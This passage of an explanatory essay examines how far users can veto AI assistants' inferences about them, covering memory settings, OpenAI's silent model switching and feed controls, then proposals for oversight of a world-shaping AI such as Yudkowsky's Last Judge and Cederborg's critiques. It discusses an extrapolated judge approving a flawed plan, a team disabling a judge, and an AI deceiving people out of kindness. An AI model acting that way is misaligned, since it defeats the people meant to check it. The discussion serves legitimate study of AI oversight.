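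The most effective control is to switch off memory or use one of the temporary or incognito chats that all three companies introduced. The assistant then has no history from which to infer what a wiser Dana would want. In Yang's experiment, models that received the executive's requests without the earlier conversation always complied. But Dana also loses the help that depends on her history, such as getting aisle seats without asking, even if she only wants the assistant to stop guessing about her motives.

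### What the settings leave alone

Training builds general assumptions about what is good for people into an assistant, even one with no memory of Dana. On October 29, 2026, for example, OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people on ChatGPT's free and low-cost plans (Releasebot, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*). Most users are probably better off. A user who enjoyed the flattery could ask for a warmer style but couldn't keep using the earlier version.

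Dana can't see everything the model infers about her either. According to the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI doesn't show users some models' private reasoning, except perhaps in summary. In March 2026, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT that could set out a plan at the start, which let users redirect it while it worked. This makes it easier to stop an action in time, but it helps less with vetoing an inference, because the assistant can list what it will do without revealing that it has inferred Dana is weak-willed.

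A veto can also disappear when a ChatGPT conversation becomes too long for the model to process, because the system then cuts part of it and prioritizes the newest and most relevant material. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know this has happened or which parts the model can still access. If Dana said "stop assuming I regret betting" three weeks ago in the same conversation, that instruction may have been cut while a hundred later messages about money remain. She would do better to put it in her custom instructions.

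Companies can change what a setting does, even by accident. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced how long one of its models thought about each question. It unintentionally lowered the "Extended" setting as well, so users who had chosen that setting got less thinking than before until OpenAI restored it in early February. A setting called "don't infer my motives" could fail in the same way, and users would find it much harder to notice.

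Users also cannot keep a model whose dispositions suit them. When OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer ones. A company has good reasons not to run every old model forever, and Dana has no right to make it do so. But if she has spent months finding an assistant that argues with her as much as she likes, she may have to start again if the company retires it.

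### The dispute over model switching

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, an older model that many people found warmer. Users noticed and protested. OpenAI then restored GPT-4o for paying users, so by September the people who used it had often deliberately chosen it.

OpenAI was also under pressure to protect users in distress. In late August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued the company over ChatGPT's conversations with him. On September 2 OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, even if the user had selected a different one.

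Near the end of the month, subscribers began to complain that GPT-5 was answering emotional messages they had sent to GPT-4o. ChatGPT hadn't notified them of the switch. Some said ordinary expressions of feeling had triggered it. The subscribers had paid to choose a model and thought OpenAI was treating adults like children. They found no setting to turn the switching off.

Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, replied that the system chose a model separately for each message, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. On October 3, OpenAI announced that it had improved GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, to handle such conversations as well as the reasoning model. It would now route those conversations to GPT-5 Instant when a user had selected a non-reasoning model or left the choice to GPT-5's automatic mode. OpenAI repeated that ChatGPT would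 name the active model when asked.

This reply met only part of the complaint. A user has to suspect a substitution before she asks about it, and the people in Yang's experiment who sent an altered letter show how easily someone can miss one. OpenAI had announced the policy on its website, but a user could not learn from that announcement when the policy had just applied to her. A user who did ask would learn which model had answered but still could not refuse it.

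OpenAI still had a serious case for switching models. Few people would want it to defer to a suicidal teenager's choice of model. Acute distress can cloud judgment, as Feinberg allowed, and the worst outcome is irreversible. The intervention was also mild, since the user still got an answer and could keep talking.

But such a system acts on many people who aren't in danger. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector correctly flagged 99 percent of these users and correctly ignored 99 percent of everyone else. By the earlier formula for mistaken blocks, it would be wrong about roughly 87 percent of the people it switched. OpenAI's detector looked for a broader range of distress, which would lower that percentage, but it may also have been less accurate. Earlier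 in October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that restrictions meant to protect people with mental health problems had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many users who had no such problems.

Switching someone to another model by mistake does far less harm than missing a crisis, so these numbers don't show that OpenAI should have stopped switching users. They do make it harder to defend switching users without telling them. A short notice would have let users who were fine understand what had happened. OpenAI could also have offered them the original model's answer, except when there were signs of immediate danger. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so users could no longer choose that model.

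The Model Spec wouldn't have prevented the dispute even if GPT-4o had followed it perfectly, because the product's router decides which model receives the message. A rule that the model should ask before departing from a user's wishes doesn't help her if the router has already sent her message to a different model.

### Controls over recommendation feeds

People have had longer to object to social media feeds than to AI assistants, and the law lets some of them veto a method of choosing what they see. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommendation system that doesn't use profiling, and users don't have to explain why they want it. Under the older General Data Protection Regulation, someone who objects to profiling that a company bases on its legitimate interests has to cite her particular situation, and the company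 can continue if it shows compelling grounds. She can stop the profiling unconditionally only when it is for direct marketing.

A right to a feed without profiling does little for users if the app keeps undoing their choice. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over this, and in October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ruled that Facebook and Instagram had made the option too hard to find. The apps also went back to the profiled feed when users closed them or moved to another section, so users had to repeat their veto each time. The court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to save users' choice, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal.

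Opting out of an algorithmic feed may not undo its earlier effects. In "The political effects of X's feed algorithm" (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people to the algorithmic feed shifted some of their political opinions in a conservative direction, but moving people in the other direction had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led users to follow new accounts, and they kept following them after it was turned off. If the same is true of assistants, Dana could turn off personalization in June and still have the preferences that five months of remarks had taught her.

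Other controls let people reject an inference, but the system may keep acting on it. For a 2022 study by the Mozilla Foundation, almost 23,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded what YouTube recommended after they rejected a video. Compared with sending no feedback, choosing "don't recommend channel" prevented 43 percent of similar unwanted recommendations, and choosing "not interested" prevented only 11 percent.

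Alexander Liu and colleagues got a very different result in "How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos" (2024). They had automated accounts watch many videos on one topic, then tested ways to remove that topic from the recommendations. Clicking "not interested" removed 88 percent of the unwanted recommendations on average. The automated accounts probably had an easier task, because each watched a single topic and then persistently rejected its videos, while Mozilla's volunteers had mixed histories and less patience. Both studies are old for a system that changes constantly. Liu and colleagues also found that 44 percent of the people they surveyed didn't know the button existed, so they couldn't benefit from it however well it worked.

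In December 2025 Instagram went further and began showing some users the topics it had inferred they liked in its short videos, so that they could add or remove topics. This solves the golfer's first problem, since he can see "golf" on the list before anything has gone wrong. The list would help less with inferences that aren't topics. Dana could see "horse racing" on hers, but not whether Instagram shows her racing because she enjoys it or because she finds it hard to look away.

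### Which vetoes Dana really has

| What Dana stops | What she can do now | How much of a veto it is |
|---|---|---|
| A single action | Repeat the instruction | Usually real, though the company's fixed rules or the model's judgment can still prevail |
| An inference about her | Correct it, or delete the note and the chat | Partly a formality, because she can't tell whether it still affects the answers |
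| A method of idealizing | Turn off memory or disconnect a source of data | Real but crude, because she loses useful help as well |
| Idealization altogether | Write "just do what I ask" in her custom instructions | Absent, because training and the company's fixed rules stay in place |

Any assistant has to interpret requests, and no setting could give Dana a model without dispositions, so the last row is less alarming than it looks. She has a stronger complaint about the second row, because a company could do much more to show her that a correction has worked.

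A developer could borrow Liu's method by creating test accounts with histories like Dana's, telling the assistant in half of them to stop assuming that the user regrets betting, and then making the same ordinary requests in all of them for a month. If the assistant left betting out of its suggestions for Saturday just as often in both groups, the correction would have had no effect, even if the assistant had agreed to it.

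## Vetoes when an AI idealizes everyone's preferences at once

If Dana dislikes how her assistant idealizes her preferences, she can turn off its memory or switch to another assistant. She would have neither option if a single AI, far more capable than any person, were reshaping the world for everyone. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay proposed that such an AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would agree on wanting if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had matured further together.

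The AI would extrapolate the preferences of everyone alive and act only where the results strongly agree. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would still object to an AI that turned people into paperclips, but they might keep disagreeing about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the paperclips and leave the toppings alone. Yudkowsky wanted the strength and clarity of preferences to count as well as the number of people who hold them. A weak and confused preference among 60 percent of people might lose to a strong and clear one among 10 percent. He also thought it should be easier to break up an agreement than to create one. He meant the proposal only as a starting point. The AI would ask what people wanted to replace it with, and might then replace itself with a constitution or shut itself down.

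It is doubtful that everyone's extrapolated volitions would be coherent. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) argues that humanity has no consistent set of goals, and cites wars and trade disputes as evidence. These conflicts show that people disagree now, but Yudkowsky's proposal requires them to agree only after extrapolation, and only about some things. Still, if there are several equally good ways to extrapolate Dana's preferences, the same is probably true for eight billion other people, and there may not be much they would agree on under every extrapolation. Laukkonen and colleagues prefer not to assume that human flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint. Arbital's answer is that the AI should do nothing where people's volitions conflict, and that if they conflicted everywhere, the designers would probably have extrapolated them badly.

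### Should the past have a veto?

The programmers of such an AI might want to look at the future it would produce before switching it on. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans of 1800 judging the America of 2000. Some would be horrified that the federal government had forced every state to accept a few people's opinion that black people were people. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a mistake if it led to that. Yudkowsky expects that something about a good future would horrify us too.

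The example shows that horror is an unreliable guide, but who would have been horrified depends on whom we ask. Enslaved Americans would have judged the end of slavery differently from the people who owned them. The Americans of 1800 also didn't have to live in 2000. Their descendants made the changes over two centuries and could argue about each one. A powerful AI might make equally large changes within the lifetimes of the people horrified by them. So the example is a good argument against letting people bind their descendants, but a weaker one against letting them refuse what an AI would do to them.

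Yudkowsky considers appointing a Last Judge, someone known for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The judge couldn't ask for a few improvements, or for a future with herself in charge. This limit protects everyone else from her tastes only if the programmers can't keep revising the AI and asking her again. Otherwise she could keep refusing until an outcome suited her.

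Even a yes or no could be very hard for a judge to give. Yudkowsky worries that if an AI extrapolated an infant in isolation, the result might not be a human adult, because the wish for the infant to become one belongs to the parents. A judge might see weeping parents in the predicted future, alongside wise-sounding arguments that the AI had been right to let their children develop differently. Yudkowsky doesn't expect this to happen, but he says he wouldn't get all ten right if he wrote down ten questions of this kind. He leaves open whether a safe design would need a judge.

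### Checking the result without taking it over

Arbital illustrates the trade-off with another historical example, in which the ancient Greeks build an AI to carry out humanity's extrapolated volition. If they looked at the result, they might be appalled to find no glorious deaths in battle and change it to suit themselves. If they refused to look on principle, they might miss a programming error that led the AI to turn them into paperclips. Looking catches mistakes, but it tempts those who look to replace everyone's extrapolated values with their own present ones. It could also be dangerous in itself, since a predicted future might contain things that could take over a viewer's mind.

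Arbital suggests a single human judge who can tell the programmers only whether to proceed. To enforce this limit, the judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no. The explosives would prevent the judge from explaining a veto, but they would also give the judge a strong reason to approve.

A more elaborate proposal gives the veto to extrapolated people. It responds to the fear that 90 percent of humanity might turn out, even on reflection, to want a world in which they could own artificial people as slaves. The procedure has four stages:

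1. The AI extrapolates everyone alive and works out what they would agree on.
2. It separately extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed. They can approve or reject the first result but can't amend it.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore others' wishes and welfare if they had unchecked power.
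4. The extrapolated contributors vote on the new result. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down safely, and its makers think again.

The contributors have to judge whether a result is too horrible to allow, not whether they could get something better by refusing, so the procedure removes their strategic thoughts about the later stages. It also removes everyone else's worry about being checked, so that they don't design a future that only just passes.

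Arbital defends the contributors' special position by arguing that nobody can fairly demand that they use their own power to build something they would regret. That is a good reason to let them refuse to run the AI, but it doesn't explain why people who contributed nothing can't refuse what it does to them. Dana would be one of eight billion people in the first stage and would have no vote in the second. Even a contributor's actual self has no veto, because the AI consults only her extrapolated self.

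### An actual judge or an extrapolated one?

Yudkowsky thinks his proposal already includes a safeguard, because the AI changes its plans now if people would predictably be horrified later. What people decide today carries some weight, but their future selves' horror may outweigh it. He expects direct voting to take over once people are wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. Until then, the AI treats an actual refusal as evidence to weigh. Groll would say that humanity's will is at most substantially decisive, like that of Carl, the confused patient who refused a feeding tube.

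An extrapolated judge has the advantage of understanding what she is judging. But in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* (2023), the AI safety writer Thomas Cederborg argues that she would inherit the faults of the extrapolation that produced her. He imagines programmers extrapolating a man called Steve and giving the result a veto. Their method rests on a mistaken assumption about what a human mind is, so it produces something very intelligent that isn't really a wiser Steve. This judge understands the mistake, but it also knows that it didn't come from a human. That makes it uncomfortable about stopping a project that humans started, so it approves a terrible plan.

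Even with his own veto, the actual Steve wouldn't stop the plan either, because he doesn't see what is wrong with it. The AI has no reason to object, since its goal comes from the programmers' faulty definitions.

One possible precaution is to require the extrapolated judge to approve of the method that produced her. Cederborg points out that this would favor minds that like any method that leads to them, and exclude minds that see a flaw in the one used. If the AI used similar assumptions to extrapolate humanity, the requirement would remove the judges who might have caught the error.

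This judge is contrived, but safety checks often have this problem. Suppose the extrapolation has a one in ten chance of containing a disastrous flaw. A judge who independently catches nine flaws out of ten would reduce the risk of disaster to one in a hundred. If the flaw also corrupts the judge, the risk stays at one in ten. An actual person is more independent of the extrapolation, but may not understand what she sees. The project could require approval from both an actual and an extrapolated judge, which should catch more errors but would also stop more good plans.

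Cederborg doesn't oppose having a judge. He compares one to a seatbelt, which is useful unless the driver thinks it makes every crash harmless. He also worries that a team afraid of losing to a rival might disable a judge who kept saying no.

### Influence over preferences about oneself

Cederborg would rather protect people earlier, when the AI decides what to want for them. He came to this view because of a flaw in a version of Yudkowsky's proposal in which delegates for all the extrapolated people negotiate in a kind of parliament. To make majorities listen to minorities, the delegates bargain as if the AI might pick one of them at random and do whatever that person wants. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) shows that this gives the most power to the people who most want to hurt others.

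Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note on Arbital. In his version, 1 percent of people sincerely want to put everyone else in hell, which is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the other 99 percent all want heaven for everyone, and heaven is worth +1 to each of them, then without a deal each can expect

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01.

They would therefore accept a future worth nothing to them if the 1 percent promised not to vote for hell, and the 1 percent could take everything else. Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough not to start the bargaining from a random dictator.

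Cederborg thinks this is one symptom of a more general problem. A clever enough AI could find ways around most limits on how it treats Steve, so what matters most to Steve is which preferences about him the AI adopts. If billions of other people decide those preferences, he has no particular reason to expect them to be good for him. Cederborg therefore argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) that each person must have meaningful influence over which preferences about her the AI adopts. He considers this necessary for safety, but not sufficient.

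He then argues that no AI that does what a group wants can meet this condition. In his example, Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else wants him to stop liking it, and the AI can change him without side effects. They all agree about everything else, including that they feel equally strongly about this issue and that the group's will is for Dave to change. Nobody has any views about autonomy or whether the AI should obey the group.

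If the AI leaves Dave alone, it isn't doing what this group wants, and if it changes him, it has adopted a preference about him over which he had no influence. Since it has to do one or the other, Cederborg concludes that it can't both follow the group and give each member the influence he demands for them.

Cederborg's argument works, but partly because of how he defines an AI that does what a group wants. His definition excludes an AI that follows the group on everything except changes to people's own minds, though such an AI could still do most of what Yudkowsky hoped for. "Meaningful influence" is also vaguer than a veto. The example leaves no room for compromise, but in a more ordinary case an AI might give Dave's wishes ten times the weight of anyone else's and still sometimes overrule him.

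A defender of Yudkowsky could add that real people care about autonomy. If they still cared after extrapolation, they might tell the AI to leave Dave alone. But he would be safe only as long as everyone else's extrapolated selves thought he should be.

Yudkowsky considered giving each person's volition control from the start. He rejected this because a collective system could later decide to give individuals more power, but a system of separate individuals couldn't rewrite the rules for how they affect one another, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would be permanent. This is a serious reason for caution, but it assumes that the collective system would use its power to correct mistakes well. If the mistake was letting other people decide what happens to Dave, those people might not see it as a mistake.

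### If everyone could block everything

At the other extreme, the AI could act only if nobody would be worse off. This would rule out putting anyone in hell. But Cederborg argues that with billions of people, anything the AI might do would make someone worse off. Doing nothing would too, so the rule would leave the AI with no permitted option.

Even very rare objections would be enough to cause trouble. Suppose that eight billion people each have a veto over a proposal, and each independently has a one in a billion chance of objecting to it. The chance that nobody objects is

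(1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^8,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0003,

or about one in 3,000. If refusing everything leaves the world as it is, such a veto also favors people who are comfortable now. Someone who owned slaves in 1800 could have blocked abolition because it would make him worse off.

It seems natural to limit each person's veto to preferences that concern her. Cederborg's 2023 post suggests a rule like this, under which the AI would ignore anyone's preference about Steve unless it counted as concern for his well-being or Steve would approve of the AI considering it. Fanatics could then no longer demand that the AI torture Steve, but the AI could still build a bridge that one person in a billion disliked.

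The rule protects Steve from people who hate him but not from people who mean well. If four billion people wanted Dana to give up betting for her own good, their preferences would count as concern for her well-being, and she couldn't exclude them. Dropping the exception for well-meant preferences would let her exclude them. But then the AI couldn't act on parents' wishes for a newborn baby unless it could work out what the baby "would approve". That wording is also a problem for adults, because it lets the AI predict Steve's approval without asking him. The rule could instead require actual approval from people who can give it, such as Dana, and use predictions only for people who can't.

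It is also hard to say which preferences are about a person. Someone who wants every betting site to close may never have heard of Dana, but she couldn't bet online if the sites closed. If their preference counts as about her, so does almost any preference about the world she lives in, and everyone can again block everything. If it doesn't count, people can get around her veto by stating their wishes in general terms. Dave's neighbors, for example, could ask the AI to make sure that nobody enjoys cracking their knuckles.

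Vetoes over one's own life can also conflict with what everyone wants. The economist Amartya Sen proved this in 1970 with an example about a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. A prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let a libertine enjoy it. The libertine most wants the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides only about his own reading, the prude refuses the book and the libertine reads it, though both would prefer that the prude read it. An AI can't give each of them the final say over his own reading and also follow every preference they share.

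Mapping Ignorance reports that the philosopher Hun Chung has extended the result to people who understand the same events in different ways. The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people could waive such rights. For example, the prude might offer to read the book if the libertine promised not to. Neither would lose anything by this, since nobody has to use a veto.

Cederborg's rule would usually avoid the conflict by ignoring what each man wants the other to read. The libertine would then get the book, and both men would end up with a result they like less than another possible one, which seems a reasonable tradeoff for being left alone. But if the prude sincerely believes that the book will corrupt the libertine, his preference counts as concern for the libertine's well-being, and the conflict returns.

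A narrower veto over changes to one's own body and mind would be more workable. It would protect Dave however his neighbors worded their request, and it would rarely stop anyone from building a bridge. It would stop the AI from removing Dana's wish to bet, though it wouldn't keep her betting sites open. Hard cases would remain because a good argument also changes someone's mind, as does growing up in one kind of society rather than another.

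Some limits needn't depend on anyone's veto. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness that even humanity's extrapolated volition couldn't override. If Yudkowsky's AI concluded that a wiser humanity would approve of deceiving people out of kindness, it would deceive them, whereas an AI with this floor would not. Honesty would help people notice what the AI was doing to them. But an AI could still change Dave against his will while being honest with him and obeying the laws his neighbors had written.

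### Agreeing on standards for each AI

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject a single AI that serves humanity's combined preferences. They doubt that anyone can compare everybody's preferences on one scale. They also think that no company or government able to build an impartial AI would have an incentive to do so, and that trying would give a few people immense power. They propose many AI systems instead, each following standards suited to its role. The people affected would negotiate those standards, as they already do for other social roles. For example, a self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and an assistant would respect its user's choices without harming other people.

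This makes agreement much easier to reach. Dana and a neighbor who hates gambling only have to agree on what an assistant may do when its user wants to bet, not on how good a life with betting is. They might both accept that it should warn the user once and then obey, because the neighbor wouldn't want an assistant to overrule him about his own money.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would sometimes give particular people a veto. For example, they suggest letting copyright holders refuse an AI that could produce copyrighted short stories, even if most users say they would enjoy it and counting preferences would favor allowing it. They argue that respect for people requires taking their claims of ownership seriously, and also that everyone would prefer such a policy on reflection. The first argument gives copyright holders a reason of their own to refuse, but the second makes their veto depend on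 an idealized preference, so they would lose it if the public turned out to prefer free stories on reflection.

More generally, the paper holds that standards should be justified to each person "on grounds that none can reasonably reject". The word "reasonably" keeps one stubborn person from blocking everything, but it also gives Dana less than a veto, because a refusal counts only if someone judges it reasonable.

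Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that when people don't reach an agreement, an AI could follow the standards they would have agreed to. They note that some guessing is unavoidable, since no agreement covers every case. But Dworkin's objection to hypothetical contracts applies here too. If Dana took part in the negotiations and refused a standard, it would be odd to impose it on her on the grounds that she would have accepted it in a better negotiation. Guessing is much easier to defend when it fills a gap in an actual agreement.

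Their other answer is that people often don't need to agree. If an AI system has little effect on anyone else, each person can use one that follows her own goals. Dana could have an assistant that reopens her account when she asks, and her neighbor could have one that never mentions betting. Disagreement is more dangerous when one person's AI can seriously harm others, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that people will negotiate minimum safety standards for those cases. An AI that reshaped the whole world would affect everyone, so nobody could opt out of it by choosing a different one.
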